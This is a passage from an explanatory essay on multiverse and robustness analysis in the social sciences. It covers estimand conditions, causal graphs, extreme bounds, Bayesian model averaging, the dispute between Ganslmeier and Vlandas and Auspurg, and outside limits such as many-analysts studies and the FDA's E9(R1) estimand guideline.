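Okubo demonstrated this with simulated data in which the true total effect was 0.5 and the five available controls included one mediator. Two procedures based on the lasso, a technique that keeps useful predictors and discards the rest, chose the controls automatically. Both kept the mediator in all 300 simulated datasets and underestimated the effect by 0.42. None of their 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. The published versions of these procedures assume that someone has already removed ineligible variables, so Okubo doesn't blame the procedures. When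 Okubo removed them first, using the correct causal model, one of the procedures gave unbiased estimates.

The estimand condition therefore requires a causal model as well as a stated target, which may be a lot to ask in some fields. Rohrer and colleagues point out that people in observational psychology are often uncomfortable discussing causes explicitly.

### Building the condition into the definition

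Recent work has made the estimand requirement, previously offered as advice, part of the definition of a multiverse analysis. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* requires every specification in the set to refer to a common target quantity, "or at least to quantities that are comparable". Whether quantities are comparable can be disputed, as it could when Simonsohn and colleagues converted the results of different hurricane models into additional deaths. Prallon (2026), in *How Robust are Robustness Checks?*, proposes a "robustness radius" that measures how far the estimands of the robustness checks lie from that of the main specification.

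Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, a guide for several disciplines, separate two judgements that the word "reasonable" combines. A specification is defensible if it could survive peer review as the only analysis in the paper. Specifications are equivalent if a researcher can treat them as interchangeable. In their procedure, the researcher first collects the defensible specifications, then uses Types E, N and U to reduce them to what they call a principled multiverse, and then preregisters the result. They also recommend judging whole specifications as well as single options, because two defensible options can clash, as when a researcher applies an aggressive outlier rule to a small sample and then fits a complex model.

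Okubo goes furthest in turning the condition into a procedure. The researcher declares the effect she wants to estimate. Where scholars dispute the role of a control, she draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, for each position. For each graph, she then uses a mathematical rule, the generalized adjustment criterion, to list the sets of controls that would identify the declared effect if that graph were true. She runs the whole grid once and reports the results separately for each graph.

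Suppose, for example, that the target in the depression study is the total effect, and that researchers agree that age is a confounder but disagree about the role of pain. If pain is a mediator, the only valid choice is to control for age alone. If pain affects depression but has no link to inflammation, it is valid to control for age alone or for both age and pain. If pain causes both inflammation and depression, the only valid choice is to control for both age and pain.

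Okubo then splits the spread of the estimates into two parts. The within-graph part *W* is the variance among the estimates that each graph allows, averaged over the graphs. The between-graph part *B* is the variance of the graphs' average estimates. The *structural share*, *B* / (*B* + *W*), is the share of the spread that comes from disagreement about causes. Del Giudice and Gangestad's two small sets have averages about 0.17 apart, so with equal weights *B* is about 0.085² = 0.0072. Their ranges are so narrow that *W* can't be much above 0.0004. The structural share is therefore about 95% or higher, so nearly all of the remaining disagreement is about fatigue.

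A mixed set can also make a result look more settled than it is. In another of Okubo's simulations, the analyst was unsure about two of the five controls, which gave four candidate graphs. Across all 32 combinations of controls, every estimate had the same sign and 98.7% were significant. Yet the average estimate was 0.50 under the true graph and 0.39, 0.20 and 0.09 under the others. Someone who saw only the pooled results would call the finding robust without learning whether the effect was 0.50 or 0.09.

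The procedure gives different verdicts on real data:

- **Union wages.** Okubo estimated how much more union members earn. In the pooled set, one specification in five was negative, and the average estimate was only 1.05 times its combined standard error, against a conventional threshold of 2. Scholars dispute whether occupation and industry are confounders or mediators here. Under each of six candidate graphs, the wage premium was positive and significant.
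- **Job training.** Estimates of a programme's effect on earnings ran from a loss of about $8,500 to a gain of about $1,700. The instability came from specifications that ignored what people earned before the programme. Where the graphs treated earlier earnings as a confounder, the regression estimates were near a gain of $1,000, and results from an actual experiment were compatible with those graphs.
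- **Hurricane names.** If people prepare less for storms with feminine names, then damage is partly a result of the name and shouldn't be a control. Okubo drew graphs for both sides of this dispute, and the effect was weak and rarely significant under all of them.

The job-training case is the most convincing, because the experiment provided a check from outside the set of specifications. The union result depends on the graphs that Okubo considered. In a seventh graph, occupation both affects whether people join a union and changes as a result, and no set of controls in the data can identify the premium.

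The structural share can also be high because of sampling noise alone. Okubo simulated a case in which the disputed variables made no difference, so the true answer was the same under all four graphs. In single datasets, the share still had a median of 49% and sometimes exceeded 90%. Okubo therefore recommends reading it alongside the actual size of the gap between graphs.

### The sorting still needs a judge

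Rohrer and colleagues agree that Types E, N and U may be "perfectly sensible on a theoretical level", but object that, in practice, sorting specifications into these types depends heavily on what the researcher knows about the subject and about statistics. Even in the simulated example, Del Giudice and Gangestad had to judge whether a drop of 0.06 in validity was small enough to ignore. They decided it was, which is fair when it changes an effect of 0.20 by about 0.012, but they set no general threshold. They suggest using simulations to see how similar options need to be, but someone still has to decide how much change in the conclusions is too much.

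The people who decide which specifications answer the same question may also have a stake in the result. In 2019, Stern and colleagues used a multiverse analysis to challenge a study by a team that included Del Giudice and Gangestad, on whether women's preferences for men's bodies shift over the menstrual cycle. Stern's team used five cues of upper-body strength, such as shoulder-to-hip ratio, as alternative measures. Del Giudice and Gangestad object that only two of the five independently predicted raters' judgments of the men's physical dominance, and that a composite of those two gave larger effects. Their evidence is of the right kind, because it concerns what the cues measure and not whether they support the hypothesis. But they were defending their own finding when they ruled out the other three cues, so a neutral reader might want someone else to decide.

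As a safeguard, they require a researcher to justify each classification with theory or evidence, and she shouldn't use the outcome to do so. They judged the weak fourth marker by its low correlations with the other markers and with the gene variant, without looking at how well it predicted depression. This makes it hard to tilt the sorting towards a preferred result, at least if she sorts before seeing any estimates. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool (SMART) for Defining Multiverse Analyses* describes software that helps with this by recording each decision and its justification in a file that can serve as a preregistration.

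Type U decisions are a bigger difficulty. Del Giudice and Gangestad suspect that these "will not be uncommon", and Rohrer and colleagues expect them to be common, since social scientists are often unsure what causes what. Each disputed control with two possible roles doubles the number of causal graphs, so five disputed controls give 32. Okubo reduces the number by dropping self-contradictory combinations and merging graphs that allow the same specifications, and thinks that most studies need only a handful. The union study still needed seven. Separate analyses do make more work for the author and the reader, as Rohrer and colleagues object, but a single pooled set doesn't remove the disagreement about causes. If the union study had pooled its specifications, readers would have mistaken that disagreement for a fragile finding.

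A more serious limit is that researchers can't sort specifications by a causal graph they haven't thought of. When Okubo left the true graph out of the candidates, the estimates under each wrong graph still agreed closely with one another and were significant, and nothing in the results showed that all of the graphs were wrong. Okubo also added an unmeasured confounder that every graph missed, and the estimates were then too high by 0.20 even under the otherwise correct graph, with no warning sign. García Meixide and Ríos Insua explain why adding specifications can't help. Comparing two analyses reveals only the difference between their biases, so it can't detect a bias they share, such as one from ignoring how ill the patients were.

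Critics have applied the estimand condition to other people's sets of specifications. Rohrer and colleagues cite a reanalysis of a many-analysts study in which keeping only the analyses that plausibly shared an estimand greatly reduced the variation between teams. When the sociologist Katrin Auspurg made a similar case against a very large multiverse analysis in political science, Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025) answered in *Reply to Auspurg* that what counts as justified "is itself heavily contested". Okubo sides partly with each. Auspurg can write down a rule against controlling for the results of a treatment, but applying it requires a causal claim that the data don't supply, though a causal graph at least lets others check that claim.

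A graph determines which controls belong, but not which outcome measure, sample or outlier rule is best. For those choices, the researcher needs evidence about validity and precision, which she may not have.

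## The view that the set should be broad and the data should weight it

A researcher choosing between outcome measures, samples or outlier rules often has neither a causal graph nor good evidence to guide her. Some methodologists think that, instead of choosing, she should include every option that someone could credibly defend, run all the combinations, and use the data to decide how much weight to give each specification.

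Young and Cumberworth (2025), in *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, the opening chapter of their textbook, argue that authors know more than their readers. An author usually chooses her model after seeing the data, so a short list of specifications may reflect what she saw rather than theory. Researchers also do not reliably explain their choices. Auspurg and Brüderl, in *Theory-Guided Research*, cite a finding that only 25% of the papers in one sociology journal in 2016 and 2017 justified their choice of control variables.

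A broad set also guards against one researcher's narrow view of what is plausible. Young and Cumberworth warn that a researcher who drops a specification because "nobody would run that model" is probably wrong, since independent teams given the same data try almost anything plausible. Running a broad set also takes little time, since their software runs 1,000 specifications in seconds on an ordinary computer and about 100,000 in an hour.

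### Leamer's extreme bounds

In *Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics* (1983), Leamer proposed varying the control variables. In his *extreme bounds analysis*, the researcher picks the variable of interest and sorts the others into *free* variables, which go into every regression, and *doubtful* variables, which may be left out. She then reports the smallest and largest estimates that any treatment of the doubtful variables can produce. The finding is sturdy if both estimates have the same sign and fragile if the range between them includes zero.

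Leamer's example was whether executions deter murder. He sorted the variables by which ones each of five imaginary analysts was sure mattered. His "right winger" was sure only that punishment matters, and his "bleeding heart" was sure only that economic conditions do. For two of the analysts, every estimate showed executions reducing murders. For the other three, the estimates ranged from a reduction to an increase. Leamer concluded that the finding was too fragile to believe.

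All five analysts had the same data and the same list of variables, so their conclusions differed only because they sorted the variables differently. Michael McAleer, Adrian Pagan and Paul Volker objected in 1985 that the division into free and doubtful variables is arbitrary, and that a researcher can make a finding look fragile or sturdy by moving variables between the groups.

The algebra shows how. Leamer allowed any linear restriction on the doubtful variables, such as forcing two of them to have equal effects, as well as leaving them out. The range is then

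bounds = (b + b₀)/2 ± ½√((V − V₀) × χ²)

where b is the estimate with all the doubtful variables included and V is its variance, b₀ and V₀ are the same quantities with all of them left out, and χ² is the usual statistic for testing whether the doubtful variables jointly predict the outcome. Suppose that b is 0.30 with a standard error of 0.10, and b₀ is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.06. If χ² is 25, the bounds are 0.15 and 0.55, and the finding is sturdy. If χ² is 100, they are −0.05 and 0.75, and it is fragile.

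So the better the doubtful variables predict the outcome, the more fragile a finding becomes, even though that is when leaving them out is hardest to defend. The researcher can narrow the range again by reclassifying her best predictors as free. In his 1985 answer to his critics, Leamer wrote that "a fragile inference is not worth taking seriously", a line Young and Cumberworth use as an epigraph. That is fair if the specifications at the two extremes are worth taking seriously, but in extreme bounds analysis a specification that fits terribly can set a bound just as one that fits well can.

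### Two million growth regressions

Economists faced the same problem in explaining why some countries grow faster than others. By the early 1990s they had proposed dozens of causes, from inflation to political coups, usually based on a few cross-country regressions. In 1992, Ross Levine and David Renelt tested these claims with a version of extreme bounds analysis and found that almost none held up. One of the few exceptions was the share of national income that a country invests.

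Xavier Sala-i-Martin objected that hardly anything could pass such a test. If a researcher runs enough regressions, one will eventually give the wrong sign, and the variable will fail. In *I Just Ran Two Million Regressions* (1997), he looked at the whole distribution of estimates instead of its extremes. He weighted each regression by how well it fitted, and counted a variable as robust if at least 95% of the weighted distribution lay on one side of zero.

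| | Levine and Renelt (1992) | Sala-i-Martin (1997) |
|---|---|---|
| Variables in every regression | investment share, initial income, secondary schooling, population growth | initial income, life expectancy, primary schooling |
| Variables that came and went | up to three at a time, from a small pool | three at a time, from 58 |
| Rule for a robust variable | both extreme bounds have the same sign | 95% of the weighted distribution on one side of zero |
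| Verdict | almost nothing is robust | 22 of 59 variables are robust |

Sala-i-Martin's design gives 30,856 regressions for each of the 59 variables, or about 1.8 million in all. A single regression could disqualify a variable under Levine and Renelt's rule but would barely affect the result under Sala-i-Martin's.

The two studies differ in their lists as well as their rules, so the change of rule doesn't account for the whole gap. The lists also depend on causal judgements that neither rule tests. Secure property rights and an open economy probably raise growth partly by increasing investment. Levine and Renelt held investment fixed in every regression, which removes that part of the effect from their estimates. A variable could therefore fail their test because it raises growth mainly through investment. They knew this, and tested separately whether variables were related to investment.

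### Young's model space

Cristobal Young and his co-authors brought this tradition into sociology and widened it beyond control variables. Their set, which they call the "model space", also varies the type of regression, the definitions of variables and the way of calculating standard errors. *We Ran 9 Billion Regressions*, which Young wrote with John Muñoz in 2018, used simulated noise to show that a researcher who can choose among many plausible models will find far too many false effects, and that examining the whole distribution of estimates exposes most of them. Just 33 yes-or-no decisions produce 8.6 billion specifications.

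In 2017, Young and Katherine Holsteen proposed summarising the distribution by treating the spread between models as a second source of error. The ordinary standard error measures how much an estimate would vary from one sample to another. They add the variance of the estimates across the set to the sampling variance, take the square root, and divide the estimate by the result to get a robustness ratio. An estimate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.08 is 2.5 standard errors from zero and would count as significant. If the estimates across the set have a standard deviation of 0.10, the combined error is about 0.13 and the ratio is about 1.6, below the usual threshold of 2. Okubo's figure of 1.05 for union wages is the same kind of ratio.

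Young and Cumberworth would limit the set by admitting only inputs that a careful author might use for a single published estimate, and would then report every estimate those inputs can produce. For each control, the author asks whether it is strictly necessary or possibly a bad control. She also asks whether another form of equation would be credible, and whether she could define any variable differently and perhaps better. *Visualizing vastness*, another recent statement of the approach, likewise begins with a general estimand, such as the effect of gender on wages, before it brings in all the plausible models. On paper, then, this view is closer to the estimand condition than its billions of specifications suggest.

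Young and Cumberworth use two thought experiments to explain what they are trying to approximate. The first is a "super log file", in which statistical software records every regression an author ever runs and publishes them all with the paper. The author could then see an estimate only if she was willing to show it, but the file would contain only the models that occurred to her. The second is a task force of experts with rival views, in which any specification that a member credibly argues for enters the set. Young and Cumberworth admit that a computer cannot match the breadth of such a task force, because the author still has to think of the alternatives.

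Their approach is less useful for explaining why the estimates differ. Young and Cumberworth measure each option's influence with a linear regression of the estimates on the options, which gives an average shift per option. Linde and colleagues show the weakness of this method with the hurricane names example. Specifications that use the linear model of log deaths give estimates in two separate ranges, so the model's effect probably depends on the other options, and a single average hides that.

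### Weighting by fit

The robustness ratio counts every specification equally, so it leaves the problem of dilution where it was. *Bayesian model averaging* replaces the equal count with a weight for each specification. The researcher starts with a prior probability for every model on her list, and updates it with the data:

weight of model M = P(M) × P(data | M) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the models)

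The first term is the prior probability that M is the right model. The second is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the observed data under M, averaged over all the values its coefficients might take. When a model has many coefficients, most of their possible values fit badly and lower this average, so the marginal likelihood penalises complexity without a separate rule. The final estimate is the weighted average of the models' estimates. Its variance includes both the uncertainty within each model and the spread between the models' estimates.

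Researchers often approximate the marginal likelihood with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that falls as fit improves and rises with each extra coefficient. With equal priors, a model's weight is proportional to exp(−BIC/2), so a model whose BIC is 10 points lower than another's gets about 148 times the weight.

Weighting specifications by the data stops a critic from reducing a well-fitting one to a small share of the influence simply by adding dozens that fit badly. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's grid of 32, the one good specification has about 3% of the influence if all count equally. If each of the other 31 scores 10 points worse, weighting gives the good one about 83%.

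Carmen Fernández, Eduardo Ley and Mark Steel applied the method to the growth dispute in 2001, with 41 candidate variables and 72 countries. They broadly agreed with Sala-i-Martin that some variables matter. They also found that the probability was spread thinly over a great many models, with none close to dominating. Semken and Rossell later used Bayesian averaging on the data about teenagers and technology.

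*RobustiPy*, a software library that automates this kind of analysis, provides a smaller example by reproducing a study of how local spending on adult social care in England relates to the well-being of carers. The original paper reported an estimate of 0.1825. The unweighted median estimate is 0.2016, while weighting by BIC gives 0.1818 and two similar criteria give 0.1825 and 0.1826. Here weighting lowered the estimate by about 10%, and the choice among the three criteria made almost no difference.

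In that example, seven social and health variables and 13 year indicators go into every regression, and only eight controls vary, which gives 256 combinations. Varying all 28 variables would have given more than 268 million. The software's fixed and varying groups are the same as Leamer's free and doubtful variables, and the user still decides which variables go in each.

### What fit leaves undecided

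Weighting by fit can make the problem of mediators worse. In the earlier example, the specification without the mediator gave the correct total effect of 0.30, and the one with it gave 0.15. If the one with the mediator fits better by 10 BIC points, it gets over 99% of the weight, and the weighted average is 0.151. That is about half the total effect, yet it comes with a small standard error and a formal justification. The unweighted average of 0.225 was closer to the truth. More data would move the weighted average even closer to 0.15, because the better-fitting model's BIC advantage grows with the sample.

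Weighting models by the data still requires a prior, and giving every model the same prior probability implies a belief about how many controls belong. With 18 possible controls, only 988 of the 262,144 combinations contain three or fewer, so equal priors put less than half a percent of the initial probability on the right model being that small. Equal priors also give two near-copies of a model, taken together, twice the influence that model should have, unless the researcher judges which models are redundant, as Simonsohn and colleagues left the expert to do.

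The weights also depend on the accuracy of the data. Antonio Ciccone and Marek Jarociński showed in 2010 that the list of variables Bayesian averaging picks out as causes of growth changes with the source of the income figures, so the weights in that case partly reflected measurement errors.

The most important limit for very large sets is that the formula compares the probability of the *same data* under different models. It can weigh one set of controls against another because both predict the same outcome for the same observations, but it can't compare specifications that use different outcome measures or different samples. In political science, the choices of outcome measure and sample matter a great deal.

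### A test with 3.6 billion estimates

*Estimating the extent and sources of model uncertainty in political science* (Ganslmeier and Vlandas, 2025) combines Leamer's exhaustive approach to controls with the wider range of decisions found in multiverse analysis. It covers the generosity of welfare states, democratization, the provision of public goods in Chinese regions, and trust in institutions.

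For the welfare state they took 33 countries between 1960 and 2016, and chose 18 explanatory variables from a review of earlier research. Every variable took its turn as the one of interest, with the others as possible controls. Eighteen variables give 262,143 combinations, not counting the empty one. They crossed these with:

- seven samples of countries, grouped by type of welfare state
- three time periods
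- six measures of generosity
- four ways of allowing for fixed differences between countries and between years
- three ways of calculating standard errors

The five decisions can be combined in 1,512 ways, and the full grid has 396,360,216 regressions. Each regression yields an estimate for every variable in it, for a total of about 3.57 billion estimates. The other three topics needed only 9 to 12 million regressions each.

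Most of the 18 variables were significant in only 20% to 40% of their estimates, at the lenient threshold of p < 0.1. Almost all of them also had many significant results in each direction, so an author could have found "evidence" that the same factor expands the welfare state and that it shrinks it. Results for democratization and public goods were similar. But for trust in institutions, where the data came from a large survey of individuals, variables such as satisfaction with the government kept the expected sign and were mostly significant. Ganslmeier and Vlandas reasonably cite this as proof that their method doesn't automatically produce fragile results.

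They then asked which decisions were responsible. In the simplest of three tests, they drew a specification at random, changed one choice, and recorded whether the result moved between significantly positive, significantly negative and not significant. Over 50,000 repetitions for each variable, changing the sample moved the result between these categories far more often than changing the controls. In a neural network trained to predict the result from the choices, the controls also mattered least, and the sample and the outcome measure mattered much more.

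Ganslmeier and Vlandas expected the complaint that many of their specifications were bad, so they tried three remedies. They dropped regressions in which the variable of interest had a correlation above 0.5 with any control, along with those that contained more than one measure of party politics. They kept only the best-fitting 10%, judged by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is similar to BIC. And they weighted every estimate by a measure of its model's fit, much as Sala-i-Martin had. The variables looked about as fragile each time.

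These checks are weaker than they look. The first filter can throw out good specifications, because a control that is strongly correlated with the variable of interest makes the estimate less precise but may be the confounder that the analysis most needs. The AIC has the same limit as the marginal likelihood, because it can only compare models fitted to the same data. A single ranking of the whole grid would largely sort specifications by sample size and outcome scale. Separate rankings for each combination of sample and outcome would avoid that, but they would not address the variation between samples and outcomes, which accounts for most of the instability.

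The cut-off is also a choice. *Left Parties and Women’s Political Representation*, a tutorial for an R package on Ganslmeier's website, keeps the best 25% of models instead of 10%. In the tutorial, the analyst also enters the lists of outcomes, samples and standard errors by hand. One of the three standard-error options is the plain kind, which assumes independent observations. Yearly figures from the same country usually are not independent, so plain standard errors tend to be too small and produce spurious significant results of either sign. Simonsohn and colleagues would probably exclude that option as statistically invalid.

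Ganslmeier and Vlandas also found that averaging over random subsets of the choices gives nearly the same shares as the full grid, so researchers without much computing power can use the method. They also take this as reassurance that a few bad options aren't driving the result. That doesn't follow, because random subsets will on average contain bad options in the same proportion as the full grid.

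### Auspurg's reanalysis and the reply

Katrin Auspurg replied with a letter in the same journal a few months later. Quantitative Social Research's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), a notice from her institute in Munich, gives her position as "robustness is better assessed with a few thoughtful models than with billions of regressions". It adds that selecting models by fit can mislead. She reanalysed the link between union density (the share of workers who belong to a union) and social spending. According to Rohrer and colleagues, many of the models were no longer justified once she had fixed a target estimand, and those models had produced much of the variability.

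In their reply, Ganslmeier and Vlandas pointed out that more than 65% of the coefficients were statistically insignificant even in Auspurg's restricted set. They took this as confirmation of their own finding, since the association between unions and spending could not be called robust on that evidence. They also disputed her restrictions. The fixed-effects model she favours, which compares each country only with itself over time, can increase bias in some circumstances, and leaving out controls to avoid colliders risks leaving out confounders.

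The 65% is weaker evidence of instability than they suggest, because an estimate can be insignificant without being unstable. If a real but modest effect has a 35% chance of reaching significance in each analysis, about 65% of the analyses will miss it, even if every one of them estimates the same effect without bias. With only a few dozen countries, an estimate can stay close to one value across specifications and still have a wide confidence interval. Showing instability would require estimates that change sign or size by more than sampling error explains. Linde and colleagues report that the estimates became more stable after Auspurg removed most of the unjustified specifications. Both sides could therefore be right, if the association is more stable than the full grid implied but estimated too imprecisely to be established.

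They could also both be right about the sources of variation. Ganslmeier and Vlandas complain that Auspurg offers no evidence for doubting the importance of samples and measures, and their own evidence that results shift with both is strong. But unions may well affect spending differently in Scandinavia and in southern Europe, and pensions may respond differently from unemployment benefits. Results that change between such options may be accurate estimates of different effects.

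Ganslmeier and Vlandas address the central dispute most directly through the example of *power resource theory*, which holds that strong unions and left-wing parties build generous welfare states. They ask whether researchers should test it on all the OECD's mostly rich members, on the European Union, or only on western Europe, and note that each choice can lead to a different conclusion. Measures of fit can't settle the question, because each group of countries is a different set of data. The theory's supporters might settle it by saying which countries the theory covers, but they could do so after seeing which group gives them the result they want.

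## The view that people outside the study should set the limits

On this view, people who benefit from a result should not define the set of specifications used to test it, however expert or honest they are. Anyone who knows power resource theory well enough to say which countries it covers probably has an opinion on whether it is true. Del Giudice and Gangestad had a similar conflict when they ruled out three measures of body strength while defending their own study.

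Heyman, Pronizius and Buchanan (2024), in *Crowdsourcing Multiverse Analyses to Examine the Robustness of Research Findings*, accept that a multiverse analysis is less prone to bias than a single analysis, but note that a researcher can still "selectively add or omit pathways". An omitted pathway is as hard for readers to notice as an unreported outcome, and researchers often leave outcomes unreported. Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-Analyzing the Multiverse*, cite surveys in which 50% to 60% of psychologists admitted to leaving out some of the outcomes they had measured, and a comparison with a study registry in which 70% of studies had not reported all their outcomes.

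Outsiders can draw up the list of options themselves, or they can approve a list that the researcher proposes.

| Arrangement | Who decides | When | What binds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdsourced options | Researchers who volunteer suggestions | Ideally before the analysis | Admission rules written by the project |
| Literature review | Whoever runs the review | Any time | Published analyses and the review's search rules |
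| Expert panel | Specialists in the field | Before the analysis | Agreement within the panel |
| Adversarial collaboration | Researchers with opposing views | Before the analysis | Each side's consent |
| Many-analysts study | Independent teams, though the lead team can omit an analysis | Before they see one another's results | Conditions announced at recruitment |
| Preregistration | The author | Before the analysis | A public record of the plan |
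| Registered Report | The author proposes and journal reviewers approve | Before the results | The journal's acceptance of the plan |
| Drug trial | The company proposes and the regulator agrees | Before the trial | The regulator's later decision on the drug |

### Asking outsiders for the options

In crowdsourcing, many researchers suggest how they would analyse the data, and the project team builds its set of specifications from their answers. Heyman, Pronizius and colleagues turned the proposal into a step-by-step tutorial in *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses to explore the impact of different data-processing and analysis decisions* (2025). They tried the method on a large international project about semantic priming, the tendency to recognise a word faster after a related one, and concluded that it is feasible and makes the analysis more objective.

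The trial is better evidence that the approach is feasible than that it is objective. At least nine of the tutorial's 66 authors, including the first and the last, also co-wrote the project's main paper, *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2025). Some of the people running the exercise were therefore insiders, though an insider who collects other people's suggestions still has less control than one who writes the list alone.

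A crowd can also make the set much larger. If a study has five decisions with three options each, and the crowd adds one option to each decision, the number of specifications grows from 243 to 1,024. Someone then has to decide whether a single suggestion is enough to admit an option, and a lenient rule makes dilution more likely.

Another way to set the limits is to review published analyses instead of asking people for suggestions. In *Garden of forking paths in ERP research*, Šoškić, Styles and colleagues studied the N400, a change in the brain's electrical activity about 400 milliseconds after a person reads a word that doesn't fit its context. They systematically reviewed the N400 literature, selected 14 complete analyses to cover the full range of methods in it, and ran them on data that an independent team had donated. They used complete analyses because a grid can combine options that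 nobody would use together. But the reviewer still chooses the search rules and, in this study, the 14 analyses.

Panels rely on agreement among specialists. Wacker's *Increasing the Reproducibility of Science through Close Cooperation and Forking Path Analysis* (2017) proposed that researchers in a field cooperate on a multiverse analysis, and Short and colleagues describe the method as several experts settling the choices together. CoScience, a project on personality and brain activity, works this way. Its *Visualisation of Forking Path Analysis* plots the results as specification curves and marks the main specification that the members agreed on. The members run the research, so they are outsiders only in the sense that no single lab controls the set. That still offers some protection, since a choice that suits one lab's hypothesis may not suit another's.

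In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree about a claim design a test of it together. Auspurg, for instance, could have agreed with Ganslmeier and Vlandas on which countries and controls to include before anyone ran a regression on welfare states. Each side can refuse options that would bias the set of specifications against its position. But they might settle the dispute by admitting everyone's options, which would mix estimands, as Del Giudice and Gangestad warn against doing. If they disagree about causes, they would do better to agree on two sets and report them separately, as Okubo does with causal graphs.

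### Rules for many-analysts studies

Many-analysts studies have the most detailed rules. For *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (2021), Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues drafted guidance and asked a panel of methodologists, many of whom had run such studies, to comment on it. The panel members then rated ten recommended practices on a nine-point scale without seeing one another's ratings. Every practice received a median rating of at least eight.

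Several of the practices limit the influence of the lead team, the researchers who organise the study. The lead team should give the analysts the data and the question without revealing which analysis it prefers or what it expects to find. Before anyone begins, it should announce the conditions for excluding an analysis. The teams shouldn't discuss their analyses until all have submitted, and the final report should give the number of omitted analyses and the reasons. Aczel and colleagues also want the results of omitted analyses in a supplement. The three conditions of Simonsohn and colleagues don't require this.

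A many-analysts study collects the specifications that analysts prefer, which are usually far fewer than all the reasonable ones. The guidance suggests splitting each submission into its choices and recombining the compatible ones into a grid. If two teams differ at each of five decisions, their two specifications produce a grid of 32, including 30 that nobody proposed. Outsiders have supplied every option in that grid, but someone still has to check whether the combinations make sense.

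The lead team also keeps control of the question and how precise it is. If it asks whether happiness depends on age, each team can define happiness and age for itself. This shows how differently people read the question but makes the answers hard to compare. A more precise question limits that variation.

The panel could not settle how to judge whether an analysis is valid, how many analysts a study needs or who should qualify. One solution is to have other analysts judge validity. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) had at least five analysts reanalyse each of 100 published studies and used peer evaluations to assess whether the reanalyses were statistically appropriate. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original within a set tolerance, so how evaluators treat disagreement matters a good deal.

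### Fixing the set before the results

A researcher who preregisters her set of specifications still chooses it alone, but she can't quietly change it after seeing the results. Short and colleagues want the registration to include how she found the options, which combinations she excluded and why. Linde and colleagues advise researchers with limited computing power to run only the most important specifications, and consider preregistration essential in that case.

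A public plan constrains researchers only if someone compares it with the paper. Olsson-Collentine and colleagues cite a study of 67 clinical trials in five leading medical journals, which found that 42% of the outcomes specified in advance went unreported. An author could leave out inconvenient specifications in the same way, but a reader with the registered grid can count the results and see that some are missing.

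Registered Reports add outside approval. The author submits the plan to a journal, reviewers comment on it before the results exist, and the journal then agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the results. The semantic priming project used this format. The journal accepted its protocol in July 2022, and the results appeared in September 2025.

For a multiverse analysis, the main advantage is that a reviewer can ask for a missing option when neither she nor the author knows how it will change the estimate. The author also has less reason to resist, because the paper no longer depends on a positive result. But this works only if reviewers receive a set of specifications to assess. *Open and reproducible science practices in psychoneuroendocrinology*, a review of research on hormones and behaviour, notes that preregistration and Registered Reports usually don't address the problem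 that several analyses may be equally reasonable. Reviewers can approve one sound specification without asking how many others would have been just as sound.

### How drug regulators do it

Clinical trials have the most developed system of outside approval. A company that wants to sell a drug has an interest in the result, and the regulator can reject the company's evidence. FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021) sets out the approach. It is the American version of a guideline that regulators and drug companies developed through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which finalised it in 2019.

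The guideline requires a company to define its estimand, the treatment effect it wants to estimate, before it chooses a method. Suppose that some patients in a trial take extra medication because their symptoms get worse. The company could ask how well the trial drug works whatever else patients take, or how well it would have worked if no other medication had been available. Measurements made after a patient takes the extra medication are relevant to the first question but not directly to the second, because they also reflect the effect of that medication. In an ordinary multiverse analysis, a researcher might list keeping and dropping these measurements as two options under "data cleaning". The guideline treats them as answers to different clinical questions.

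The company then specifies one main analysis for that estimand, in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it exactly. Other analyses fall into two groups:

- **Sensitivity analyses** keep the estimand and test the assumptions behind the main analysis. For example, the company can make its assumption about patients with missing data steadily less favourable to the drug until the conclusion changes, and then ask whether so large a departure is plausible.
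- **Supplementary analyses** help people understand the data more fully and need not keep the estimand. One example is an analysis that excludes patients who broke the trial's rules. The guideline warns that no relevant estimand may exist for it, because it may compare different kinds of patients in the two groups.

A finding that holds up in its sensitivity analyses usually stands even if a supplementary analysis contradicts it, because the guideline gives supplementary analyses lower priority. In a pooled multiverse analysis, the share of results that support the finding would be calculated from both kinds. The distinction between sensitivity and supplementary analyses resembles Del Giudice and Gangestad's rule that nonequivalent options belong in a separate analysis, but in a trial the company has to justify to someone else how it sorts its analyses.

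The company (the sponsor) proposes the estimand, the main analysis and the sensitivity analyses, and discusses them with the regulator until they agree. In the final report, the company must state whether it planned each analysis in advance, added it while the trial was still blinded (before anyone involved knew who had received which treatment) or ran it afterwards. If the company changes the estimand during the trial, it should usually amend the protocol, and the change can reduce the trial's credibility.

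The guideline is formally non-binding, and a company may use another approach that meets the legal requirements. But the company has a strong reason to reach agreement with the regulator, which will decide whether it can sell the drug. Academic research has no equivalent authority. If one journal refuses a paper, the author can send it to another.

Regulators also use far fewer specifications than a typical multiverse analysis. The guideline advises against changing several parts of the main analysis at once, because it is then hard to tell which change moved the result. Such combinations must be justified case by case. With five decisions and three options each, changing one decision at a time gives 11 specifications instead of 243, few enough for a regulator to examine individually. However, this approach can miss options that matter only in combination.

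Even with this structure, disputes over definitions continue. In December 2025, six years after the ICH finalised the guideline, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues listed topics in it that still needed clarification, in *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials*. They wrote on behalf of a working group sponsored by the drug industry, so the companies that must follow the rules are also helping to interpret them.

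### Do outsiders change the result?

There is little direct evidence on how limits set by outsiders change a study's results. Ideally, a researcher would propose a set of specifications, an outsider would change it before the results were known, and both versions would be run. No clear published example of this seems to exist. Reviewers of Registered Reports and drug regulators may well change analysis plans often, but published papers rarely show what the result would have been under the original plan.

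The closest case is Auspurg's reanalysis of the welfare-state data, in which removing specifications made the estimates more stable. But she chose her restrictions after the results were public, and the original researchers disputed them.

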